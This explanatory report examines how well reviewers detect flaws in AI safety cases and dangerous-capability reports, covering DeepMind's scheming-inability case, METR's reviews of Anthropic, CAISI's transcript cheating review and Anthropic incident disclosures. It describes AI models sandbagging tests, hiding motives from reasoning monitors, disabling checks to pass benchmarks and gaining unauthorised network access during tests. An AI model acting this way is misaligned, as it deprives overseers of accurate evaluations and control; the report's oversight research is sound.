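Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that could be traced to a specific place in the text. They did not test whether a reviewer would notice missing controls, or experiments too weak to support the conclusion. This gap matters for safety documents, and the second fault is close to what makes a submission hollow.

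*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them in June 2026, the weakest system found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. A developer who wants Heron 2 to look safe could exploit this without writing anything false, by leaving out the one evaluation that went badly. A checklist of required tests would help an AI reviewer notice that a standard evaluation was missing, but not a test that only the developer knew about.

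## Do reviewers find the flaws in safety cases?

Reviewers who search a safety case for flaws usually find some, but two people reading the same case can produce very different lists. In a study from the mid-2000s, two researchers together found 45 reasoning errors in three industrial safety cases, and only eight were on both lists. In 2026, six outside reviewers listed 20 doubts about a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had already raised half of them. Nobody had planted flaws in these documents, so it is unclear how many flaws the reviewers missed.

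### What a safety case contains

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm. An argument breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest ones. The case must also state its scope, including which version of the system it covers, who will use it, with what tools and for how long.

Developers can argue for safety in several ways. In an inability argument, they claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, they accept that it might be able to but claim that monitoring and other safeguards would stop it.

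Suppose the developer of the invented model Heron 2 wants to show that it could not copy itself to a computer outside the company. A short inability argument might look like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | Heron 2 cannot copy itself to a computer outside the company |
| Scope | The current version, used as a coding assistant by the company's 200 engineers for the next six months |
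| Argument | To copy itself out, Heron 2 would need a password for the server that stores it, and it cannot get one |
| Evidence | In 50 attempts in a mock-up of the company's network, Heron 2 never got a password |

The argument depends on some claims that the table leaves out, though not on Heron 2's intentions, which are much harder to establish. The mock-up must resemble the real network, Heron 2 must have tried its best in the test, and every way out must require a password. If a reviewer is 90% confident of each of these claims, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 73%.

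In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), researchers worked through part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They expected it to be very hard to reach high confidence in even the lowest-level claims, and harder still to reach it in the whole argument.

### Three ways to break the argument

A tester could turn the Heron 2 case into a flawed submission by making its argument circular. The developer would say that the 50 failures were genuine because Heron 2 is not cunning enough to fail on purpose, and would then cite the same 50 failures as evidence that it is not cunning enough. But the failures only count as evidence if Heron 2 wasn't hiding its abilities.

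A tester could also use one term in two senses. In the argument, "get a password" has to include every way of getting one, such as reading a password an engineer pasted into a chat. The test might use the phrase to mean only cracking a password. Each sentence would be true on its own, but the test would not support the claim.

The tester could instead make the test too weak to reveal the ability. For example, Heron 2 might have had ten minutes for each attempt, when the company's own security experts also failed in ten minutes and real engineers leave the model running overnight. Fifty attempts may also be too few. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 50, but it would succeed about ten times in 1,000 nights of real use.

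A careful reader could catch the first two flaws from the text. To catch the third, a reviewer would need to know the time limit and how people did on the same test, and a developer could leave both out.

### Two reviewers, three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in real safety cases. They found eight public safety cases and chose three that a reader could follow without expert knowledge. One covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, another covered storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay for ten million years, and the third covered managing Europe's airspace as a single system.

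Two of the researchers independently read each case, highlighted any reasoning they thought was faulty and noted why. They then compared their comments and agreed on which ones identified real errors.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

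Some of the disagreement in the first case is less serious than it looks, because 15 of the 29 errors were the same faulty inference. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked it four times and then ignored it. If that inference counts only once, the three cases contained 31 errors and both reviewers found five of them, which is still only about one in six.

The small overlap suggests there were more errors to find. On the same count, reviewer B found 12 errors, and reviewer A found five of them, or 42%. If the 24 errors A found were also 42% of all the errors, there were about 58 in total, and neither reviewer found 27 of them.

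This estimate is very rough. The true number would be higher if some errors were so subtle that both reviewers were likely to miss them. It would be lower if the reviewers disagreed about what counts as an error, and there is some sign that they did. Each marked two passages in the aircraft spacing case as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same ones.

The most common problem in the aircraft spacing case was evidence that did not support the claim it was attached to, a fault that a hollow submission has throughout. For example, the case gave four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of those reasons were only that someone had specified parts of the training.

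In the European airspace case, both reviewers noticed that the argument treated each region separately and ignored what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft over to the next. They agreed that the radioactive waste case was the most convincing of the three. Reviewer A had a third objection to it, but both later decided that the reasoning was sound.

Greenwell and his colleagues expected to find many errors, and nobody outside the team checked their judgements. The two air traffic cases were preliminary, and the team read only the diagrams in them, so some evidence that seemed missing may have been elsewhere in the documents. The team judged the arguments and did not try to find out whether the systems were unsafe.

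Greenwell and colleagues used the results and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers of safety cases. The list includes circular arguments, shifts in meaning and unrepresentative samples, so it covers most of the flaws in the broken versions of the Heron 2 case. They left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain any. They planned to test whether the list helps students and engineers recognise faulty arguments.

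### Arguing that a product is unsafe

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to notice evidence for what they already believe. Someone writing a safety case is at risk of it because they are looking for reasons to believe that a system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the common objections to safety cases but accept confirmation bias as a credible one. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the bias is a particular danger when a company treats the safety case as paperwork and writes it after the system is finished.

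Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, suspected that the usual way of drawing safety cases makes this worse. Many engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a tree of boxes that connects the top claim to the evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the structure of their argument. Hobbs later cited the experiment only as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. It was about how people build an argument, not how well someone else reviews it.

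His company's experience is more informative about reviewers. QNX makes an operating system for products in which a fault could injure someone. Between 2010 and 2016 it wrote six safety cases for this system, and all six satisfied the outside auditors. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how the company changed its method for the next certification in 2018. It asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, and they then tried to rule out each argument.

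The engineers found more than 20 problems that everyone had missed. QNX could not fix some of them immediately, so it sent the certifier 13 requests for permission to fix them over time.

One problem involved a tool that checks new code for mistakes. Programmers had to publish the tool's results whenever they submitted code for review. When auditors and colleagues asked whether they did, the programmers said yes. When someone asked whether they could think of a time when this had not happened, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising the code. These programmers had been worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

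Hobbs says the auditors could have found the problems he describes without the new method, but did not. This is one of the few indications of how much professional reviewers of safety cases miss. However, it is not a detection rate, and some of the improvement may have come just from looking again. The programmers' answers still suggest that reviewers who can talk to staff should ask about exceptions as well as asking for confirmation.

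### Keeping track of doubts

Engineers can also record specific doubts, called defeaters, in the safety case itself. If a defeater holds, it undermines a step or a piece of evidence in the case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle defeaters in Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases.

A reviewer may start with only a feeling that something is wrong with a claim. Someone then has to either dismiss the doubt or turn it into a precise defeater and investigate it. Until that happens, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.

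In the Heron 2 case, a reviewer might object that engineers sometimes paste passwords into their chats. If the developer shows that a filter reliably removes passwords before the model sees them, it has refuted the defeater. The objection stays on record so that later reviewers can see the answer. If the defeater turns out to be true, the developer has to change the system, change the argument, or accept the problem as a remaining risk. It can accept the risk only if the risk is small enough and the developer explains why.

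Defeaters could make a planted-error test easier to score. The tester could write down beforehand which defeater a good reviewer should raise, then record separately whether the reviewer raised it and whether the developer dealt with it.

But the method depends on someone raising doubts. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe treats each step of the argument as sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it, so a case that nobody has read critically can look the same as one that has survived a thorough review.

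### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team led by Stephen Barrett examined this safety case using Assurance 2.0. The team included Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the method.

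DeepMind's argument had the same form as the Heron 2 example. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could act covertly as well as the most skilled humans. The model would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows relevant facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

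Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total. Each first read the case alone and listed concerns. The group then checked the case's scope and logic, worked out how an AI model could cause severe harm inside a company, and judged how well the evidence supported each claim. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

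The reviewers concentrated on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had used this premise to argue that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. In its diagram, DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with the claim that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled people.

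They offered two main counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past the usual checks without anyone at the company having to hide it.

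CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, though, and DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. The accidents disprove the premise as DeepMind worded it, but they are weaker evidence about a saboteur, who has to cause harm on purpose without being stopped. They are still relevant, because a saboteur could make a change that looks like an honest mistake.

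The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank billions. This is closer to scheming because he hid the bets deliberately, but whether he needed exceptional stealth is debatable.

### Was the evidence strong enough?

DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers thought nine of them measured much the same thing. In each of the nine, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a settings file. The reviewers concluded that the 11 amounted to only about three different tests. Nearly all the tests also took place in a single session, so they would not reveal awareness that a model builds up over many conversations.

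The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests provided useful support for DeepMind's claim and two provided weak evidence against it. They rated the evidence as moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not show great stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

The reviewers also found the same circularity as in the first broken version of the Heron 2 case. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities, but did not rule this out. The reviewers argued that DeepMind had therefore assumed part of what it was trying to prove, since a model that fails on purpose already has some of the awareness the tests were meant to detect.

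The reviewers also read the works that DeepMind cited. DeepMind cited one paper to show that a harmful model would need situational awareness, but did not mention that the same paper described ways for training to go wrong without it. A reviewer who only checked that the paper existed would have missed this.

### What did the safety case cover?

The reviewers had trouble working out what the case was supposed to show. It did not define "severe harm", "basic situational awareness" or top human-level stealth. Its stated scope was internal use of the model, but it did not specify whether this meant use at DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether "AI model" included the tools, memory and other software around Gemini. The reviewers described the whole system as 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests had covered only one.

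The top claim was also broader than the argument. In the text, DeepMind mostly discussed harm through scheming, and in the abstract it called the models "almost certainly incapable" of it. In the diagram, it claimed that a model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, which would include harm without scheming.

Before the review began, DeepMind told the reviewers what it had meant by the top claim. They understood that the wording was deliberately broad because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the cause. DeepMind had said in a separate paper that society should decide which harms count as severe, but the reviewers replied that it still had to state which harms this safety case covered. DeepMind could also comment on a draft of the review.

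If the argument relies on human oversight, it is partly a control argument. This became a problem when Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to apply DeepMind's case to RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp could buy the model but not DeepMind's oversight, so the claim no longer held. RobotCorp also considered losses of $10 million unacceptable, while the reviewers had assumed a threshold of $1 billion for DeepMind.

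### How much did the six reviewers miss?

The team listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already published ten of them in its own safety case, which it still expected to hold for the near future. The reviewers added the other ten, but nobody knows how many more there were.

Their own notes record that, at the end of the project, they went back to the concerns from their first reading and found four significant ones they had not developed further. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Another was the confusion between inability and control. A team can evidently notice a flaw early and then lose sight of it.

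It is also unclear how much Assurance 2.0 helped. Many of the later findings had already come up in the first reading, when the six lists were combined, and the more experienced members raised more of them. The team thought it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information if it had been in close contact with DeepMind. But no second team reviewed the same case without Assurance 2.0, so the results of the extra months cannot be compared with those of a quicker reading.

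Some of the objections may have been too harsh. The reviewers held DeepMind's document to the standards for supporting a decision to use a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it as research. Several objections concerned material, such as a full risk assessment, that a research paper would not normally include. The reviewers had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to counter the author's bias but may increase false alarms. They had no control submission to test whether it did.

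### Checklists and AI tools

A reviewer can work through a list of common defeaters instead of relying on inspiration. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the case leaves out facts that weaken it, whether its terms mean the same thing throughout, and whether it makes sense only because the author drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The last two questions would have been useful for reviewing DeepMind's case. They also suggest checking each claim against a fixed set of prompts, such as "partial" and "assumed", much as engineers do when looking for hazards in a chemical plant.

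They did not measure whether the questions help reviewers find more flaws. Long instructions helped AI reviewers of research papers, but reminding medical reviewers to use a checklist made little difference.

AI tools can also suggest defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, which was already fairly old at the time. The researchers used part of a safety case for a drone's battery and another for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams. The two documents contained 67 claims, for which people had written 123 defeaters. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about the system, and asked it to list every defeater it could.

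In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the human analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or 14%. When the researchers asked for more defeaters for the drone, the model produced five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging a persistent obstacle, such as an attacking bird.

These figures probably understate what current models can do, but they are easy to overinterpret. The model could list doubts without limit, and some were far-fetched, such as problems with the budget. Gohar and Lutz did not report a false alarm rate. The model also had trouble identifying doubts about unstated assumptions. In the CERN case, none of its doubts concerned whether the system was monitoring the right signal. The central weakness in DeepMind's case was also an unstated assumption, that ordinary oversight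 is enough to stop people from causing severe harm.

A more basic limitation is that the model was given only the claims, not the evidence. If a developer had submitted a sound case and an unsupported one with the same claims, the model could not have told them apart. A list of possible doubts is useful to a reviewer, but someone still has to check whether the evidence resolves them.

Simpler software can look for signs that earlier reviewers were careless. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) presents a program that compares each document's length with the time someone took to approve it. In a demonstration on a safety case for a train control system, it flagged a 29-page report that an engineer had approved in just under three hours. She had also approved most of the other test reports, and the program calculated that doubting all her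 approvals would reduce confidence in the top claim by 68%. A good reviewer might be able to read 29 pages in three hours, so such a flag is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the review was bad.

### Planting an error for the decision-maker

A good review is of little use if the person making the decision doesn't understand it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed testing decision-makers' understanding directly. They were concerned that companies make decisions about AI under increasing time pressure, and that AI tools can now write safety cases that look coherent even though nobody at the company really understands them.

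Under the proposal, the decision-maker writes a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. They don't have to understand every detail, but they must say where they are relying on someone else and why that is reasonable. They then take a series of tests. In some, an expert changes a fact about the system and asks them to predict which claims in the safety case would weaken.

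Two of the tests use planted errors. In one, an expert hides an error in the safety case, asks the decision-maker to find it, and records whether and how they do. In the other, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a description of the system and its surroundings, without telling the decision-maker how many. To pass, the decision-maker has to find and explain every error, but well-argued false alarms do not count against them.

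The team designed these tests for the head of product development at RobotCorp, the imaginary robotics company, but had not yet tried them on anyone. Members of the team did write the statements of understanding, and found gaps in their own knowledge of a safety case they had helped to write. This is some reason to think real executives would find the exercise difficult.

The pass marks would need adjusting. With one planted error, a decision-maker who catches only one error in three would still pass a third of the time. If there were three errors and passing meant finding them all, someone with an 80% chance of catching each one would pass only about half the time. Counting the errors someone finds across several documents would be fairer than passing or failing them on a single document.

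The decision-maker would also know that every test document contained an error. Adding some control submissions without planted errors, and telling the decision-maker that some were included, would remove that hint and show whether they can recognise a sound safety case.

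## Would a false dangerous-capability report be caught?

Outside reviewers have repeatedly noticed when an AI developer's evidence was too weak for its conclusion, but they would be much less likely to notice invented evidence. Until October 2026 they worked mainly from the developer's own documents and its answers to their questions, so they could check the reasoning but seldom the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought small teams of evaluators into their offices, where the evaluators can see some of the original records.

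### From test run to release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Heron 2 can plan the steps for growing a dangerous virus. Software gives the model each task and saves a transcript of every message it writes and every tool it uses. A person or another program grades the answers. Someone at the company summarizes the scores in a few paragraphs of a risk report, and executives read those paragraphs before deciding whether to release the model.

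Something false or empty can enter at any of these stages.

| Stage | False or empty entry | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test run | The developer never ran the test, or ran it on a weaker version of Heron 2 | Computer logs with the date and model version |
| Transcript | Heron 2's search tool crashed in every attempt | The transcripts |
| Score | The marking program gave no credit for correct answers in an unexpected format | The answers beside their marks |
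| Report | The developer left out the one test that went badly | A list of every test it started |
| Release decision | Executives approved the release before the tests had finished | Dated minutes |

Two of these faults, the crashed tool and the bad marking, could easily be honest mistakes. Both would lower the score, and a developer hoping to show that its model is harmless has little reason to investigate a low score.

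A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its results, if true, support the conclusion. To check whether the results are true, the reviewer needs the earlier records, and may need more than a handful of them. If 20 of 400 transcripts were false, a random sample of five (the EU code's minimum for each evaluation) would have a 23% chance of including at least one false transcript. A sample of 60 would have a 96% chance, though the reviewer would still have to recognise that the transcript was false.

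### Weak arguments for agreed conclusions

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low but objected to parts of the argument.

The first assessment was about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that hiding a bad motive might not be complex. A model could learn in training never to write such motives down, and Anthropic's tests might then miss them. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

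In March 2026, METR made a similar objection about Opus 4.6. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to show that the model was not too capable. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the system card, a document Anthropic publishes with each model, three participants had first called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

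By May, METR had discovered that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", apparently in the same survey. METR had not listed this fault in March, so reviewers who had already criticised the survey seem to have found it only on a second look. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and said that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out.

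METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion in May if it had relied on the report alone. It also relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research. In March, too, METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers working before a release would not have evidence from public use. METR's published tests of these models also mostly measured software work, so they would have been less useful for checking a report about viruses.

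### What changed between versions

During the 2025 review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR's list of problems fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor. In 2026, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its sabotage report. It also removed one issue already settled in private correspondence. By then, two of Anthropic's four main claims had significant problems with their reasoning, down from three.

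The public can't see part of this improvement. For example, Anthropic privately explained why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with safety research than earlier models, and METR dropped its objection, but readers of the risk report never saw the explanation. In both 2026 exercises, METR published reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended the review of the original. The original version also better shows what a developer would have released without an outside review.

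### How METR tried to check the facts

In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions in writing. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under review. Another was that Anthropic had not seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. A third was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewers would therefore have to lie outright rather than just leave something out.

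METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. METR wanted to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, and Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack. METR could also approach other staff privately. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company's answers. This is weak reassurance, because if one in five relevant employees knew that an answer was false, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, while ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

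Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of its report. METR's question exposed the problem only because Anthropic looked into it honestly. METR could not directly verify other answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

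Anthropic volunteered another fault during the 2026 sabotage review. It had tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems. The model's true score was probably lower than the published one, so the mistake had made the model look more dangerous. Even so, METR became slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undiscovered faults.

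Other employees can also check a report. Anthropic let its technical staff read the unredacted 2025 report, so the people who had supposedly produced an invented result could have spotted it. When METR asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred, Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy, which METR also had to take on trust.

### Reading the transcripts

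The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute NIST, has looked beyond the reports of its own past evaluations to the transcripts. Hamin and Edelman described in 2025 how it searched them for cheating, which they define as solving a task in a way that makes the result misleading. For example, a model might find the answer online or exploit a gap in the marking program.

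CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three AI reviewers, a method it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. It then named any cheating it found, pointed to the relevant messages, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

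| Test | How models cheated | Share of transcripts where cheating produced a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of using the flaw | At least 4.8% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the web for solutions | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in order to pass | At least 0.2% |

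A reader of the scores alone could not have spotted any of these cases, because the marking program had recorded them as successes.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a dangerous-capability report, an error that makes the model look less capable is worse. The same method could be used to look for crashed tools, refusals and attempts that ended too early. That would catch the second fault in the Heron 2 table, and the third if the AI reviewers also saw the correct answers.

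Transcript review would not catch a missing or forged transcript. CAISI knew where its files came from because it had run the evaluations itself, but a reviewer who receives files from a developer lacks that knowledge. *BadScientist*, the study of papers about experiments that nobody ran, gives little reason to expect an AI reviewer to recognise a competent forgery by reading it.

### The incident that a search missed

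Faults that a developer discloses later can show what an earlier check missed. They are an unrepresentative sample, because they include only faults that someone found.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Any account that described these tests as isolated from the internet would have been false, even though nobody had lied.

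Anthropic had found the three incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The transcripts of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

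The first search had found three of the four known incidents, but 75% would be a misleading detection rate because the AI had never received the fourth transcript. Rep. Casar's office published a letter rightly asking Anthropic which models, dates and types of test the search had covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

### Eleven months without filters

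A more serious fault involved Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

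The February 2026 report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". It also used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic traced all but 62 of these to its own teams or to exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse the models. Staff read the 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now considers it more likely that similar faults remain undiscovered.

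None of METR's three reviews mentions the gap, although the filters were still off during the first two. This is poor evidence that METR would have missed the gap, because none of the reviews was about weapons. Anthropic's 2025 assessment explicitly left out help for novices making biological weapons, and the next assessment covered sabotage by the model itself. In May, METR reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which had separate sections on chemical and biological weapons.

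Reading the weapons sections might not have been enough either, because Anthropic had not treated the contractor platforms as a risk. A reviewer could have asked for a list of all the ways people use the models and how many exchanges the classifiers had checked for each, which would have shown that they had checked none on the contractor platforms.

Asking for the blocked or suspicious conversations would have been less useful. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so the reviewer would have received no alarming records from these platforms and might have found that reassuring.

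In an unusual check, also described in the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Such leaks may make a model's scores on those evaluations misleading.

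Anthropic accepted the criticisms and published them, but said it had not had time to address the first two in more detail. The approval is weak evidence because the model was assessing its own developer and, in part, itself. Its criticisms are more useful because people with access to the same records can check them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, including details it cannot make public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

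Two METR reviews of the August risk report had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

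The private report also contained doubts that the public one did not. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but sounded more certain than the company was.

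Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were redacted. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR has seen it, but they have to trust METR's interpretation.

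OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can examine transcripts and test versions of the model saved during training.
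- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme gives them less access than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, by 4 December, Apollo was also saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Other researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo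 from reaching a definite finding.

Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

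This last rule could matter a great deal in a fabrication case. Suppose a researcher told Apollo that a manager had thrown away a bad result. Apollo could publish the claim if it found the deleted run. Otherwise it would need confirmation from OpenAI, the company it was investigating. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo might be able to report only the refusal.

### Which fabrications would this access reveal?

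A team with access like METR's at Anthropic would have a good chance of exposing a test that never took place. It could look for the transcripts and computer logs and question the engineers who supposedly did the work, much as Energy Star officials caught false claims by contacting the laboratory directly. It could also find a test the developer had run but left out, if it could see a full list of runs and not just a folder the developer had prepared.

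Forged transcripts would be harder to spot, but the team could repeat the test. If the developer reported that Heron 2 had completed 3% of the tasks and METR measured 60%, the developer would have to explain such a large difference. A smaller gap would prove little, because honest testers also get different results when they use different tools or instructions. The team could repeat the test from outside the company if it had good access to the model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026.

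Even honest and complete records would not expose every fault. In the password test with the ten-minute limit, for example, every transcript would be genuine, and reviewers would need expertise more than access to see that the test was too weak. The same is true if the model failed on purpose. Reviewers also can't look up something that nobody recorded, like the suspicious conversations on the contractor platforms.

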